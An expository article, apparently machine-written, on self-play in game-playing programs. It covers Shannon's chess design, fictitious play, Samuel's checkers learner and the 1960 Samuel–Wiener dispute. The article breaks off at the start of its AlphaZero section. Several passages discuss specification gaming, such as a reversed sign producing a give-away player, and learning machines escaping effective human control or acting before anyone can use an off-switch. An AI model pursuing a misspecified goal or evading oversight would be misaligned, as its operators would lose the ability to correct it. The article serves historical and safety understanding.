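# Self-play and self-improvement in game-playing AI, and the safety concerns they raise

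## What self-play is and how a learning program differs from a fixed one

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. It needs only the rules, a way to tell who has won, and computing time, without human opponents or records of human games. Arthur Samuel used it at IBM in the 1950s to improve a checkers program. Some sixty years later, DeepMind used it to train AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone and came to play all three better than any person.

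The method has drawn attention well beyond games. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener cited Samuel's program as a reason to watch learning machines more closely than fixed ones, and people who expect AI systems to improve themselves have cited game programs as evidence ever since. How far these programs support that expectation depends on what they change about themselves when they learn and what their makers fixed in advance.

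### A program that does not learn

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes such a program in detail. Shannon showed why no machine could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black allow roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game allows about $10^{120}$. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

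The program looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is for a player, using a formula called an evaluation function. In Shannon's example, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The formula takes off half a point for certain pawn weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the other side's total, calculated the same way. Looking ahead through possible moves and replies is called search. In Shannon's small illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, which leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

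Evaluation and search together give the program a policy, which is a mapping from any situation to the action the program takes, or to probabilities over actions. (Shannon's word was "strategy".) This machine's policy stays the same however many games it plays. It can still be strong and hard to predict. Shannon observed that the designer could in principle calculate every move in advance, but that this would take far too long, and that with equal time the machine might well play better than the designer. But an opponent who finds a winning line can win with it again. Shannon suggested letting the machine choose at random between moves of nearly equal value, which makes the flaw harder to find but does not fix it. The machine's play could improve only if a person rewrote the program. Shannon wrote that its chief weakness was that it "will not learn by mistakes", a point he had also made in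 Scientific American in February 1950.

Shannon suggested that a higher-level program might make small changes to the coefficients of the evaluation function, look at the results of the games, and keep the values that won most often. He thought the methods then known were not very practical. Before the decade was over, Samuel had a checkers program that adjusted its own evaluation function.

### The self-play loop

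A learning program uses the results of its own play to change how it chooses actions. Most current work does this by reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In a board game the reward is commonly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already described the principle: build the machine so that a reward signal makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. In self-play the cycle runs like this:

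1. The current version of the program plays a batch of games against a copy or an earlier version of itself.
2. The rules of the game settle who won, and each result becomes a reward.
3. A learning procedure adjusts the program's parameters (numbers like Shannon's 9, 5 and 3, or the weights of a neural network) so that choices which tended to precede wins become more likely.
4. The adjusted version takes over as the opponent, or joins a pool of possible opponents, and the games begin again.

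Implementations differ mostly in the last step. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by how they draw opponents from the pool. The simplest, called vanilla self-play, always uses the latest version. Others draw evenly from all past versions or only from recent ones, or favor opponents that are hard for the current version to beat.

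Why should a program train against itself at all, when it could practise against some fixed opponent? Part of the answer lies in the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write the model as follows. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent wins with probability

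$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha d}},$$

where $\alpha$ only sets the size of a point. Equal ratings give one half. If some gap means odds of three to one for the stronger player, twice that gap means nine to one and three times the gap means 27 to one. The curve flattens as the odds grow. A program that already wins 999 games in 1,000 can get much better without its results showing it, so the rewards give the learning procedure almost nothing to work with. Against an opponent of its own strength the results stay near even, and there a small improvement shows.

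With a simulator, self-play can also generate as much training data as developers want. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) stresses the drawback that the program trains only against versions of itself. Opponents it encounters later may behave quite differently.

### What changes and what stays fixed

People decide a lot for a self-play program, which the phrase "teaches itself" obscures. An ordinary self-play system for chess, for example, has six parts that someone or something has to set.

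| Part | In chess | In ordinary self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | How the pieces move, what counts as checkmate | People supply them and training leaves them alone |
| Goal | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | People choose it and training leaves it alone |
| Parameters | Weights in the evaluation function or neural network | Training changes them constantly |
| Opponents or tasks | Which version the program plays next | They change as the program changes, on a plan that people wrote |
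| Learning procedure | The rule for adjusting weights after a batch of games | People write it and it stays as written |
| Code | The text of the program, including its search | People write it and it stays as written |

A learning program that is said to have moved beyond its initial rules has normally changed only its way of playing. After ten million games of chess, it still cannot move a rook diagonally or count a draw as a win. It may play openings that nobody showed it and that its makers do not understand, but these come from changes to its parameters.

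Turing dealt with a more general form of the puzzle: how a machine's rules of operation can change if they ought to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a time, and leaves the complete rules as they are. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because the Constitution stays in place while the ordinary laws under it change.

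That answer fits the table well, but engineers can design systems differently. Researchers have built systems that set their own tasks, and others that alter their learning procedure or their code. Turing's argument still holds for these in a formal sense, since something fixed must start the process and carry out the changes, but it would be little help in predicting what the system will do next year.

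### Learning in use and frozen systems

MacQueen and Wright point out that once self-play has produced a strategy, the system can either keep learning against new opponents or stop learning and keep the strategy as it is. A system that stops learning is frozen. After training, it behaves as a fixed program like Shannon's machine, although it got its parameters in a different way.

For anyone who has to test such systems, whether a program still learns in use matters more than whether it ever learned. A frozen system will have the same policy next month, though it may meet different situations, so earlier test results still describe that policy. If the program learns in use, the results describe only the version that was tested. MacQueen and Wright analysed frozen strategies partly because a bound on how badly a fixed strategy can do also limits how badly a strategy that keeps learning will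 do at the outset. They single out safety-critical settings as the place where initial performance matters. Regulators have their own terms for systems that continue to learn after release.

As Shannon had already pointed out, a frozen system repeats its mistakes, so an opponent who finds one can exploit it again and again. A program that learns in use might correct the fault after a few losses, but it might also learn something worse, because whoever plays against it influences its training.

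Switching off a system's learning procedure stops its parameters from changing but does not make them easier to interpret. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

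### Beating one's former self

The self-play loop assumes that a version which beats its predecessor is a better player. This assumption can fail in rock-paper-scissors, where a program could switch from always playing rock to always playing paper, then to always playing scissors, beating its predecessor each time but still losing to the first version.

Suppose version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, and each new version always plays the move that beats the one before. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. A chart of each version's scores against the previous one would look like unbroken progress, even though version 300 plays scissors and loses every game to version 1.

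Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the game being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If the game contains a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a long series of local improvements can produce no overall improvement. Elo ratings do not detect such cycles. Rock, paper and scissors each score 50 per cent against the set of all three, so they get the same rating, and the Elo model predicts an even match between any two of them, even though one always beats the other.

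One remedy is to respond to all past play instead of only the latest opponent. In fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the average of everything the other has played so far. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, pointed out that Brown's version and the modern one differ in the order in which the players update their beliefs. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, traced the modern version through rock-paper-scissors. Both players make the same moves, so each is in effect responding to its own record. They play rock once, then paper, the best reply to rock, for three rounds. Against a record of one rock and three papers, scissors would score 2 (three wins, one loss) and paper only 1, so the players switch to scissors for five rounds. They then play rock for seven rounds, paper for nine,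 and so on.

After 9 rounds the record is 1 rock, 3 papers and 5 scissors. After 900 rounds it is 280, 300 and 320, or 31, 33 and 36 per cent. An outsider who knows these proportions and plays the best single reply to a random draw from them gains 2/9 of a point per round (about 0.22) against the 9-round record, but only 20/900 (about 0.02) against the 900-round record. The proportions approach one third each, the only mixture in this game that nobody can exploit.

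The record converges, but the player's moves keep cycling in longer and longer runs. The run of scissors that ends at round 900 lasts 59 rounds, and an opponent who joined partway through could win every time with rock. To benefit from the convergence, the player has to pick its moves at random from the record.

The naive player, cycling from rock to paper to scissors, also plays each a third of the time in the long run, but only because the game is symmetric. If rock instead earned 2 points for beating scissors, and scissors lost 2, with all other payoffs unchanged, the safe mixture would be one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The average of fictitious play would approach that mixture, while the naive player would cycle exactly as before and still average a third of each. An opponent who always played rock against that average mixture would win a third of a point per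 round on average.

Fictitious self-play applies the idea to learning programs by training the current version against opponents drawn from all its predecessors. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes this as moving the program in the average direction of best response to all its past versions, and allows recent versions to be weighted more heavily than old ones.

Serious games have cycles too. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, examined nine two-player games and argue that games such as Go and StarCraft II have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and the width at each height represents the cycles among strategies of about that strength. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles in data from the chess servers Lichess and FICS and found the same shape. If they are right, self-play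 makes a program stronger because some strategies are better overall than others, but it can also circle among strategies of similar strength. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore hold that training needs a population of opponents, whose size depends on the game. Balduzzi and colleagues add that a strategy may look simply inferior because only part of its cycle has been found, as rock would to someone who had seen only rock and paper.

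### What theory guarantees, and for which games

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite zero-sum games with two players. As *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains, it implies that each player has a strategy that secures a certain value whatever the opponent does. When both players use such strategies, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium in these games, and that in a balanced game a player at the equilibrium will not lose on average against any opponent, including those it never met in training.

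The guarantee is only that a player won't lose on average. A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally only breaks even against someone who plays rock every time. The guarantee also applies only in the limit, which play can approach slowly. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error in fictitious play shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. This fits rock-paper-scissors, where playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the outsider's gain to a tenth. But Wang built a game with ten moves per player in which the error shrinks no faster than the cube root, so the same cut takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly $10^{43}$ positions. Training in chess stops long before any theorem about the limit applies, so the resulting program's strength has to be measured by testing.

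The guarantee no longer holds at all when players share interests. In a minimal example from MacQueen and Wright, two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both get 1 point if they match and nothing if they do not. One pair trained by self-play may settle on *a* and another on *b*. Each pair scores perfectly, but a player from one pair scores zero with a player from the other, even though neither has learned anything wrong. Training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can produce partners this badly matched. Bakhtin and colleagues add that no amount of computing solves the problem when the partners are people, since a game may allow any number of conventions and people use only a few of them. For example, programs that learned to talk by self-play from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

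The guarantee can fail with three players, even in a zero-sum game. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, one player can relax or defend, while two others each choose between attacking that player and attacking each other. A successful attack takes a point from its victim. If the two attackers target each other, their attacks cancel, everyone scores zero, and the first player can safely relax. An attacker that switches targets alone gains nothing, because it takes a point from the relaxed player but loses one to the other attacker. This is therefore an equilibrium, and self-play could settle there. But if both attackers switch together, each gains a point and the first player, still relaxing, loses two.

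Even without a theoretical guarantee, programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold 'em. To find out why, MacQueen and Wright studied Leduc poker, a much smaller version of the game. Their experiments suggest that self-play there ends up among strategies for which the multiplayer game is close to a set of separate two-player games.

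## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Norbert Wiener

Arthur Samuel took up machine learning in his spare time at IBM. He had a checkers program running on the company's 701 computer in 1952, finished the first version that learned in 1955, and showed it on television on 24 February 1956. He published a full account in July 1959, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. That December, Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cited IBM's checkers machines in a Chicago lecture as evidence that machines can surpass the people who make them. Samuel replied in the journal *Science* in September 1960, describing much the same program but drawing nearly opposite conclusions from it.

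### How the program chose its moves

Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. Checkers, like chess, was still too complex to search completely. He estimated that a complete search of checkers would involve perhaps $10^{40}$ choices of moves.

The program searched ahead much as Shannon's chess design did. It searched every line at least three moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and continued if someone had just made a jump (the capturing move in checkers), could make one next, or could offer an exchange. A score taken halfway through an exchange is misleading, because one side is ahead by a piece only until the other recaptures. From the fifth move on, the program continued only while further jumps were possible, and it stopped at 20 moves because it ran out of memory. Samuel usually allowed about 30 seconds a move.

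The program scored the positions at the ends of these lines with what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, an evaluation function of the same general kind as Shannon's. Each term was the difference between the two sides on some feature of the board, such as how many squares a side could move to or how many kings it had in the center. The program multiplied each term by a weight and added the results. The most important term counted pieces, with a king worth three points and an ordinary man worth two. Samuel arranged the count so that the program would trade pieces when ahead and avoid trades when behind.

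### Learning by storing positions

Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In the simpler one, rote learning, the program saved positions from actual games along with the scores its search had given them. If the program always searches three moves ahead, and in a later game one of the lines it examines ends at a saved position, the saved score already accounts for three more moves, so the program in effect searches six moves ahead. It saves the new score as well, which may extend the search to nine moves in a future game.

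The program also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost any move preserves a winning position, so a program that scores positions only by whether they are winning may move its kings around without ever finishing the game. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing a score each time the search passed it back a move. The program then chose nearer wins over more distant ones and, when losing, delayed defeat for as long as it could. Several early attempts at learning had failed because the program lacked this sense of direction.

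Tape and search time were limited, so the program also deleted any saved position whose age reached a set limit. It raised each position's age by one about every 20 moves and halved the age whenever it used the position. By 1959 the tape held some 53,000 positions. The program played a very good opening and recognized most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated the program a "rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions.

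### Alpha against Beta

The second method adjusted the weights in the scoring polynomial and needed no store of positions. Samuel drew up a list of 38 terms besides the piece count. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. Some terms were loosely related to ideas that checkers experts use, while others were unrelated to checkers lore and Samuel had found them more or less by accident. Eleven of the 38 combined two simpler terms, so that the score could reflect, for instance, that one side was ahead in mobility but behind in the center.

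Samuel first had a single player learn from both sides of the board, with little success. He then split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or stood better when the game was stopped, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these (the usual setting) the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel intended this drastic change to move Alpha away from a set of weights that no small change could improve, even though much better sets might exist.

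To change its weights after every move, Alpha needed a signal that arrived long before anyone had won. The only available measure of a position was the very formula that Alpha was trying to improve. Samuel got around this by relying on the search: the further ahead a program looks, the less it matters whether the formula at the end is a good one. Alpha therefore scored the board, made its move, received the reply, and searched ahead from the new position. Samuel called the difference between the two scores delta:

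$$\delta = \text{score from searching ahead now} - \text{score saved at the previous move}$$

If the saved score was 10 and the search now returns 16, delta is 6, and the earlier estimate was probably too low. The terms that counted in Alpha's favor should then get more weight, and those that counted against it should get less. A negative delta calls for the opposite correction, though it could also mean that Alpha chose a bad move. A formula whose score always matched the later one would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

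Alpha applied these corrections indirectly, by tracking how well each term's sign agreed with the sign of delta and giving the largest weights to the terms that agreed best. The weights were powers of two, so they varied widely. After 42 games of the later test series, the leading term had a correlation of 0.45 with delta and a weight of magnitude $2^{18}$, while a term with a correlation of 0.19 had a weight of $2^8$, about a thousandth as much. If a term's correlation turned negative, its weight changed sign. The weakest active term got a mark after every move, and a term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list and was replaced by the term at the top.

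In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a fallacy in his own reasoning about delta. A program judged only on how well its earlier scores match its later ones could succeed by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Delta would always be zero, but the play would be hopeless. He prevented this by keeping the piece count in the formula as a term the learning procedure could not alter.

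### Two series of 28 games

In the first series, Alpha began with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all weighted equally. It won 16 games and lost 12. Samuel described the games in blocks of seven.

| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Quality of play, according to Samuel |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3–4 | "Extremely poor" |
| 8–14 | 6–1 | Improving steadily, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5–2 | "Tricky but beatable", in the view of some fairly good amateurs |
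| 22–28 | 2–5 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha had its worst results in the block where it played best. This could happen because Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won, so a better Alpha soon faced a better Beta. For the same reason, the total of 16 to 12 is weak evidence of learning. There is also a better than one in four chance of getting at least 16 heads in 28 coin tosses. The better evidence of improvement came from the people who played against the program and from Samuel's own analysis. He found the rate of learning surprisingly high but the learning itself "quite erratic and none too stable". At least 20 different terms had held the largest weight at one time or another, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed.

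Samuel traced the trouble to several causes. When an opponent played badly, Alpha's position improved and this counted in favor of its weights, so he reduced the corrections for a positive delta. New terms arrived too often and rose to the top on very little evidence, so he introduced them every 32 moves instead of every eight. Spectacular moves tended to get credit that belonged to the quiet moves before them. To correct this, he extended the comparison further back until delta was large enough to count. He also required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights, since a single lucky win could pass on poor ones.

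The second series began with terms chosen from the results of the first, but without their old weights. In its first 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. After 13 or 14 games the program had identified many terms that had started with the wrong sign, and after 31 or 32 the weights were beginning to settle. Two equal players would very rarely produce 18 wins to four, but Beta had fallen behind Alpha because Samuel had made it copy Alpha less often and a programming error had stopped the copying altogether for part of the tests. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable and that he had run too few games to show that the procedure was completely stable or would find the best weights. After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

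Samuel reports in the abstract of his article that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it.

### What the program could not change

The program chose 16 terms from a list of 38 and set their weights and signs. Samuel supplied everything else, including the list, the rules, the search and the learning procedure. He accepted that a program should ideally generate its own terms, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to make one do this.

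Samuel also supplied the piece-advantage term, which he regarded as one of the instructions that defined the program's task. He remarked that if the programmer reversed its sign, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to get rid of one's own pieces. Learning would not correct this, because the program could not change that term and would adjust all the others to fit it. It could only learn to play "a better and better give-away game".

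Samuel made the remark in passing, to explain why the experimenter has to fix this term. It also shows how learning can make a small human error worse. With the wrong sign, a learning program would become more and more skilled at losing, while a program that did not learn would keep playing badly in the same way. This problem is closely related to what researchers now call specification gaming, in which a system earns the written reward in a way its designers did not intend, but here the written goal itself is wrong. In checkers, the programmer would notice within a game or two that the machine was giving its pieces away.

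### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1962 the program beat a human player, Robert Nealey, in a publicized match. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls this single win a historic event and Samuel's program a monumental achievement for its day. It adds that people exaggerated the win over time, and that Samuel's work left a false impression that checkers was a "solved" game. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the larger claim that the program had beaten the Connecticut state champion by 1961. If he means the Nealey game, his date is a year early.

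One win proves that the program could beat Nealey, but little else. A player with a one-in-ten chance of winning each game would still win a single-game match one time in ten. The match took place two years after Wiener and Samuel's exchange in Science, so neither of them was relying on it.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people took this belief to mean that a machine's makers could always interfere or change its policy, so they dismissed the writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

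Wiener distinguished learning machines from fixed programs, whose style an opponent comes to see as rigid. He said a learning machine periodically reviews its past games and looks for the weighting of factors that best fits the games it won, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that such machines could outplay their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours. He thought they showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy, even if their list of factors was rigid. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

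Wiener treated learning as one level in a series. Engineers had already built machines with a fixed policy and were beginning to build machines that improved their policy. He saw no foreseeable limit to how many levels they might add, although he expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

Wiener granted that people could probably understand any machine's behavior sooner or later. But a machine can finish its task long before they do, so their criticism may come too late to matter. Wiener argued that a switch to stop the machine does not solve this, because people may not realize in time that they should use it. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, who may have perfectly good muscles and still be unable to stand because the body sends no information about its own position.

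Wiener also described a delay that did not depend on the machine's speed. In his example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and piles of unsalable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine can cause this harm without great intelligence or speed, because it keeps producing bottles until the owner learns of the problem.

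Wiener thought learning machines would probably help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real wars, because getting enough experience would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write rules for what counts as winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

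Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which does exactly what people ask. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

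### Wiener's version of the program and Samuel's own

Wiener's 1960 article credits the checkers machines to IBM and does not name Samuel. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he completed in 1963, Wiener names Samuel and cites the 1959 paper. He is also a little more careful there, describing the program as one that "learns, or at least appears to learn" from its own experience.

Wiener's 1960 account of the results was broadly right. He gave a longer training time than Samuel's 8 to 10 hours, but both men said the program could learn to outplay its programmer. Wiener was also right that the list of factors was fixed and that the originality lay in how the program weighted them. After 42 games, four of the five most heavily weighted terms were combined terms, though Samuel had not instructed the program to favor them.

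Wiener was less accurate about how the program learned. In his description, the machine pauses between games and calculates which weighting fits its wins. Samuel's Alpha changed its weights during the game, by comparing one score with another, and used wins and losses mainly to decide whether Beta should copy it. Wiener also didn't mention that the program trained by playing against itself, which bears on his argument because a program that needs no human opponent can learn at the speed of the machine.

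Both men noticed that the program was weak in the endgame, but they explained it differently. Wiener blamed its use of one strategy throughout the game, because that strategy suited a crowded board better than an empty one. Samuel found the weakness in the program that adjusted its weights, while the program that stored positions handled most endings well. He thought stored positions helped most where results came long after the moves that caused them, or where play called for highly specialized techniques.

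Samuel's paper gives a more reassuring account of his control over the program than Wiener did. The program regularly printed its 12 leading terms with their correlations, and Samuel could restore an earlier set of weights by hand if the learning went wrong. To measure progress, he temporarily switched off the learning procedure and compared the program's choices with the moves of checkers masters in recorded games. Otherwise the program kept learning, even when it played against people. It had escaped "completely effective control" only in the sense that he could not predict its weights or moves.

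Samuel also often failed to predict the program's faults. At one stage the weights began to oscillate, much as an electrical circuit does with a long delay in its feedback. This happened because the program did not recompute a saved score after changing its weights, a detail that Samuel said might seem trivial. He found this fault, and the causes of the erratic first series, by running the program and seeing what went wrong.

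### Samuel's reply

Samuel wrote in Science on 16 September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He insisted that a machine has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone has put in. He said its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version that includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary" and reproduces a newspaper headline from that year in which IBM experts dismissed the idea that electronic brains would take over.

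The checkers program gives this reply its strongest support. Suppose that after 40 games Alpha fights hard for the center of the board. It gives weight to the center only because doing so has coincided with improvements in its score, which Samuel anchored to the piece count. An opponent might say that Alpha wants the center, but that desire is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention. If he deleted the piece count, nothing else in the program would direct it toward winning. Anyone who finds the play objectionable should therefore look for the cause in what the programmer wrote.

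Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Samuel expected programs that would tell machines how to modify their own rules, and even how to modify the way they modified them. Samuel also expected machines to program other machines and to design more powerful ones. But he held that in each case somebody would first have to show the machine how to proceed, and that this person would need a still greater understanding of the task. He explained that his own program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

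Samuel saw one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He believed the odds could improve only as people understood thinking better, and that their ability to control such a machine would improve along with that understanding.

The argument depends heavily on that last assumption, and Samuel's 1959 paper shows why it held for his program. The paper distinguished two approaches to machine learning. One trains a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which Samuel thought should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines. The other builds a highly organized system that can learn only specific things. He chose the second because it was practical at the time, and as a result he knew what every term in his formula measured.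 Someone who trains a large neural network doesn't know what each part measures in this way, so they can improve the network without understanding it better.

Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. The second option was close to the view of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other pioneers of artificial intelligence. Burck reported that they considered a person no less determinate than a computer, programmed at birth by genes and afterwards by experience. If they were right, a machine or a person could have a will even if its aims came from elsewhere.

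### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Samuel's claim about what comes out of a machine was an old one. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

In 1950, Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He pointed out that it described the machine she knew about and did not rule out machines that could do more. To the claim that a machine can never do anything new, he answered that the same doubt applies to people, whose original work may only develop what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, since machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked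 out carefully enough what they would do.

He thought the objection rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to, which is to assume that anyone who knows a fact also sees all its consequences at once. Someone who knows the rules of checkers knows, in principle, everything needed to play perfectly, yet nobody in 1950 could.

Turing also considered how much a machine might do with what people put into it. He compared some minds to a piano string, which sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent. He compared others to an atomic pile above critical size, where one neutron sets off a growing reaction, because a single idea might lead such a mind to a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could build a machine of the second kind, but did not claim to have proved it possible.

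These answers weaken the stronger readings of Samuel's claim but not its literal meaning. Turing was surprised because he had calculated hastily, and Samuel could readily agree that programmers do this. Samuel's point was that such surprise does not show the machine had a will.

### Foresight, timing and will

Wiener had begun his article with the sentence that Samuel later used against him. He wanted to show that even if everything in a machine comes from people, it does not follow that people can step in whenever they need to. Samuel defended the claim that everything in a machine comes from people. Even if that is entirely true, people may be unable to step in, because knowing where a policy came from does not tell them what it will do next or whether they will find out in time.

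The reversed sign in checkers illustrates this. The programmer supplies the rules, the learning procedure and a mistake, and the program learns to lose with increasing skill. Everything in the result comes from what people put in, and the machine has no will of its own, yet the result is the opposite of what the programmer wanted. If somebody made the same kind of mistake in the scoring of Wiener's war game, the survivors could use Samuel's principle to assign blame after the disaster, but it would not have warned them beforehand.

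Samuel was safe in practice because he had time and his program's failures did almost no harm. The games averaged 68 moves, so at 30 seconds a move each one lasted about 34 minutes. He could run 28 of them, find the results erratic, study the causes, change the program and run another series. Wiener's examples are dangerous because each lacks one of these conditions. The factory owner learns of the problem too late, and nobody can correct the program and try again after a nuclear war.

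Samuel's program therefore supports only part of Wiener's argument. It shows that a learning program can outplay its programmer and find a weighting that nobody specified. But Samuel could read the weights off a printout, so the program does not show that people will lose the ability to understand such a machine in time. Wiener also presented no evidence that military machines of this kind existed. Four years later, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he still said only that he would be very surprised if nobody was considering them.

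Samuel's denial that machines have a will is a fair objection to one passage in Wiener's article. Wiener compared machines to slaves, whom their owners want to be both intelligent and subservient, and observed that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. But the slave had purposes of his own before the master bought him, and Wiener did not explain where a checkers program would get any. Wiener's examples of the war game and the bottle factory do not require the machine to have its own purposes. They support his warning because the machine pursues only the purpose that people gave it.

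By 1964 Samuel and Wiener were closer in their views than their exchange suggests. In the U.S. News & World Report interview, Wiener said the danger came from human laziness and the worship of gadgets. If people were not smarter than their machines, he said, the outcome would be suicide rather than murder. He added that the checkers program had systematically beaten Samuel only until Samuel learned a little more about the game. He also repeated his warning that a computer used in war might win technically and destroy everything, because it gives people what they ask for without telling them what to ask for. These points are consistent with Samuel's view that intentions come from the programmer, and they make the programmer's choice of goal more important.

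### Samuel's later verdict

Samuel continued to disagree with Wiener. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declared the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on a paper Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article. He wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

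In a letter to Masani of 4 March, Samuel (1981) admitted how hard it was to write a satisfactory review when he disagreed with Wiener so much. In his drafts, he also conceded that Wiener had underestimated computers in 1952, when Wiener expected their size and complexity to keep them far behind the brain. In one draft, Samuel suggested that recent progress in chips would have made Wiener's fears much greater.

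Samuel had good reason to say that computers had done far more good than harm by 1981, but he was judging the machines then in use, which by his own account mainly stored and processed information. Wiener's 1960 warning was about learning machines that pursue a badly described goal and act faster than people can follow. Samuel named no machine of that kind that had worked safely, so his verdict does little to test the warning.

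In the draft he kept with the letter, Samuel did endorse one of Wiener's conclusions. Wiener had written in 1952 that the danger of machines did not come from any independent will or purpose, and that they merely gave material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel called this "still valid". Wiener's conclusion also describes quite well what goes wrong in his war game.

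## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone

Samuel's program could only choose and reweight terms that he had written for it. Later researchers supplied less and less of this knowledge. A backgammon program came close to the world's best players by practicing against itself, and then in 2017 DeepMind presented a Go program that started with only the rules and played random moves at first.

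### TD-Gammon

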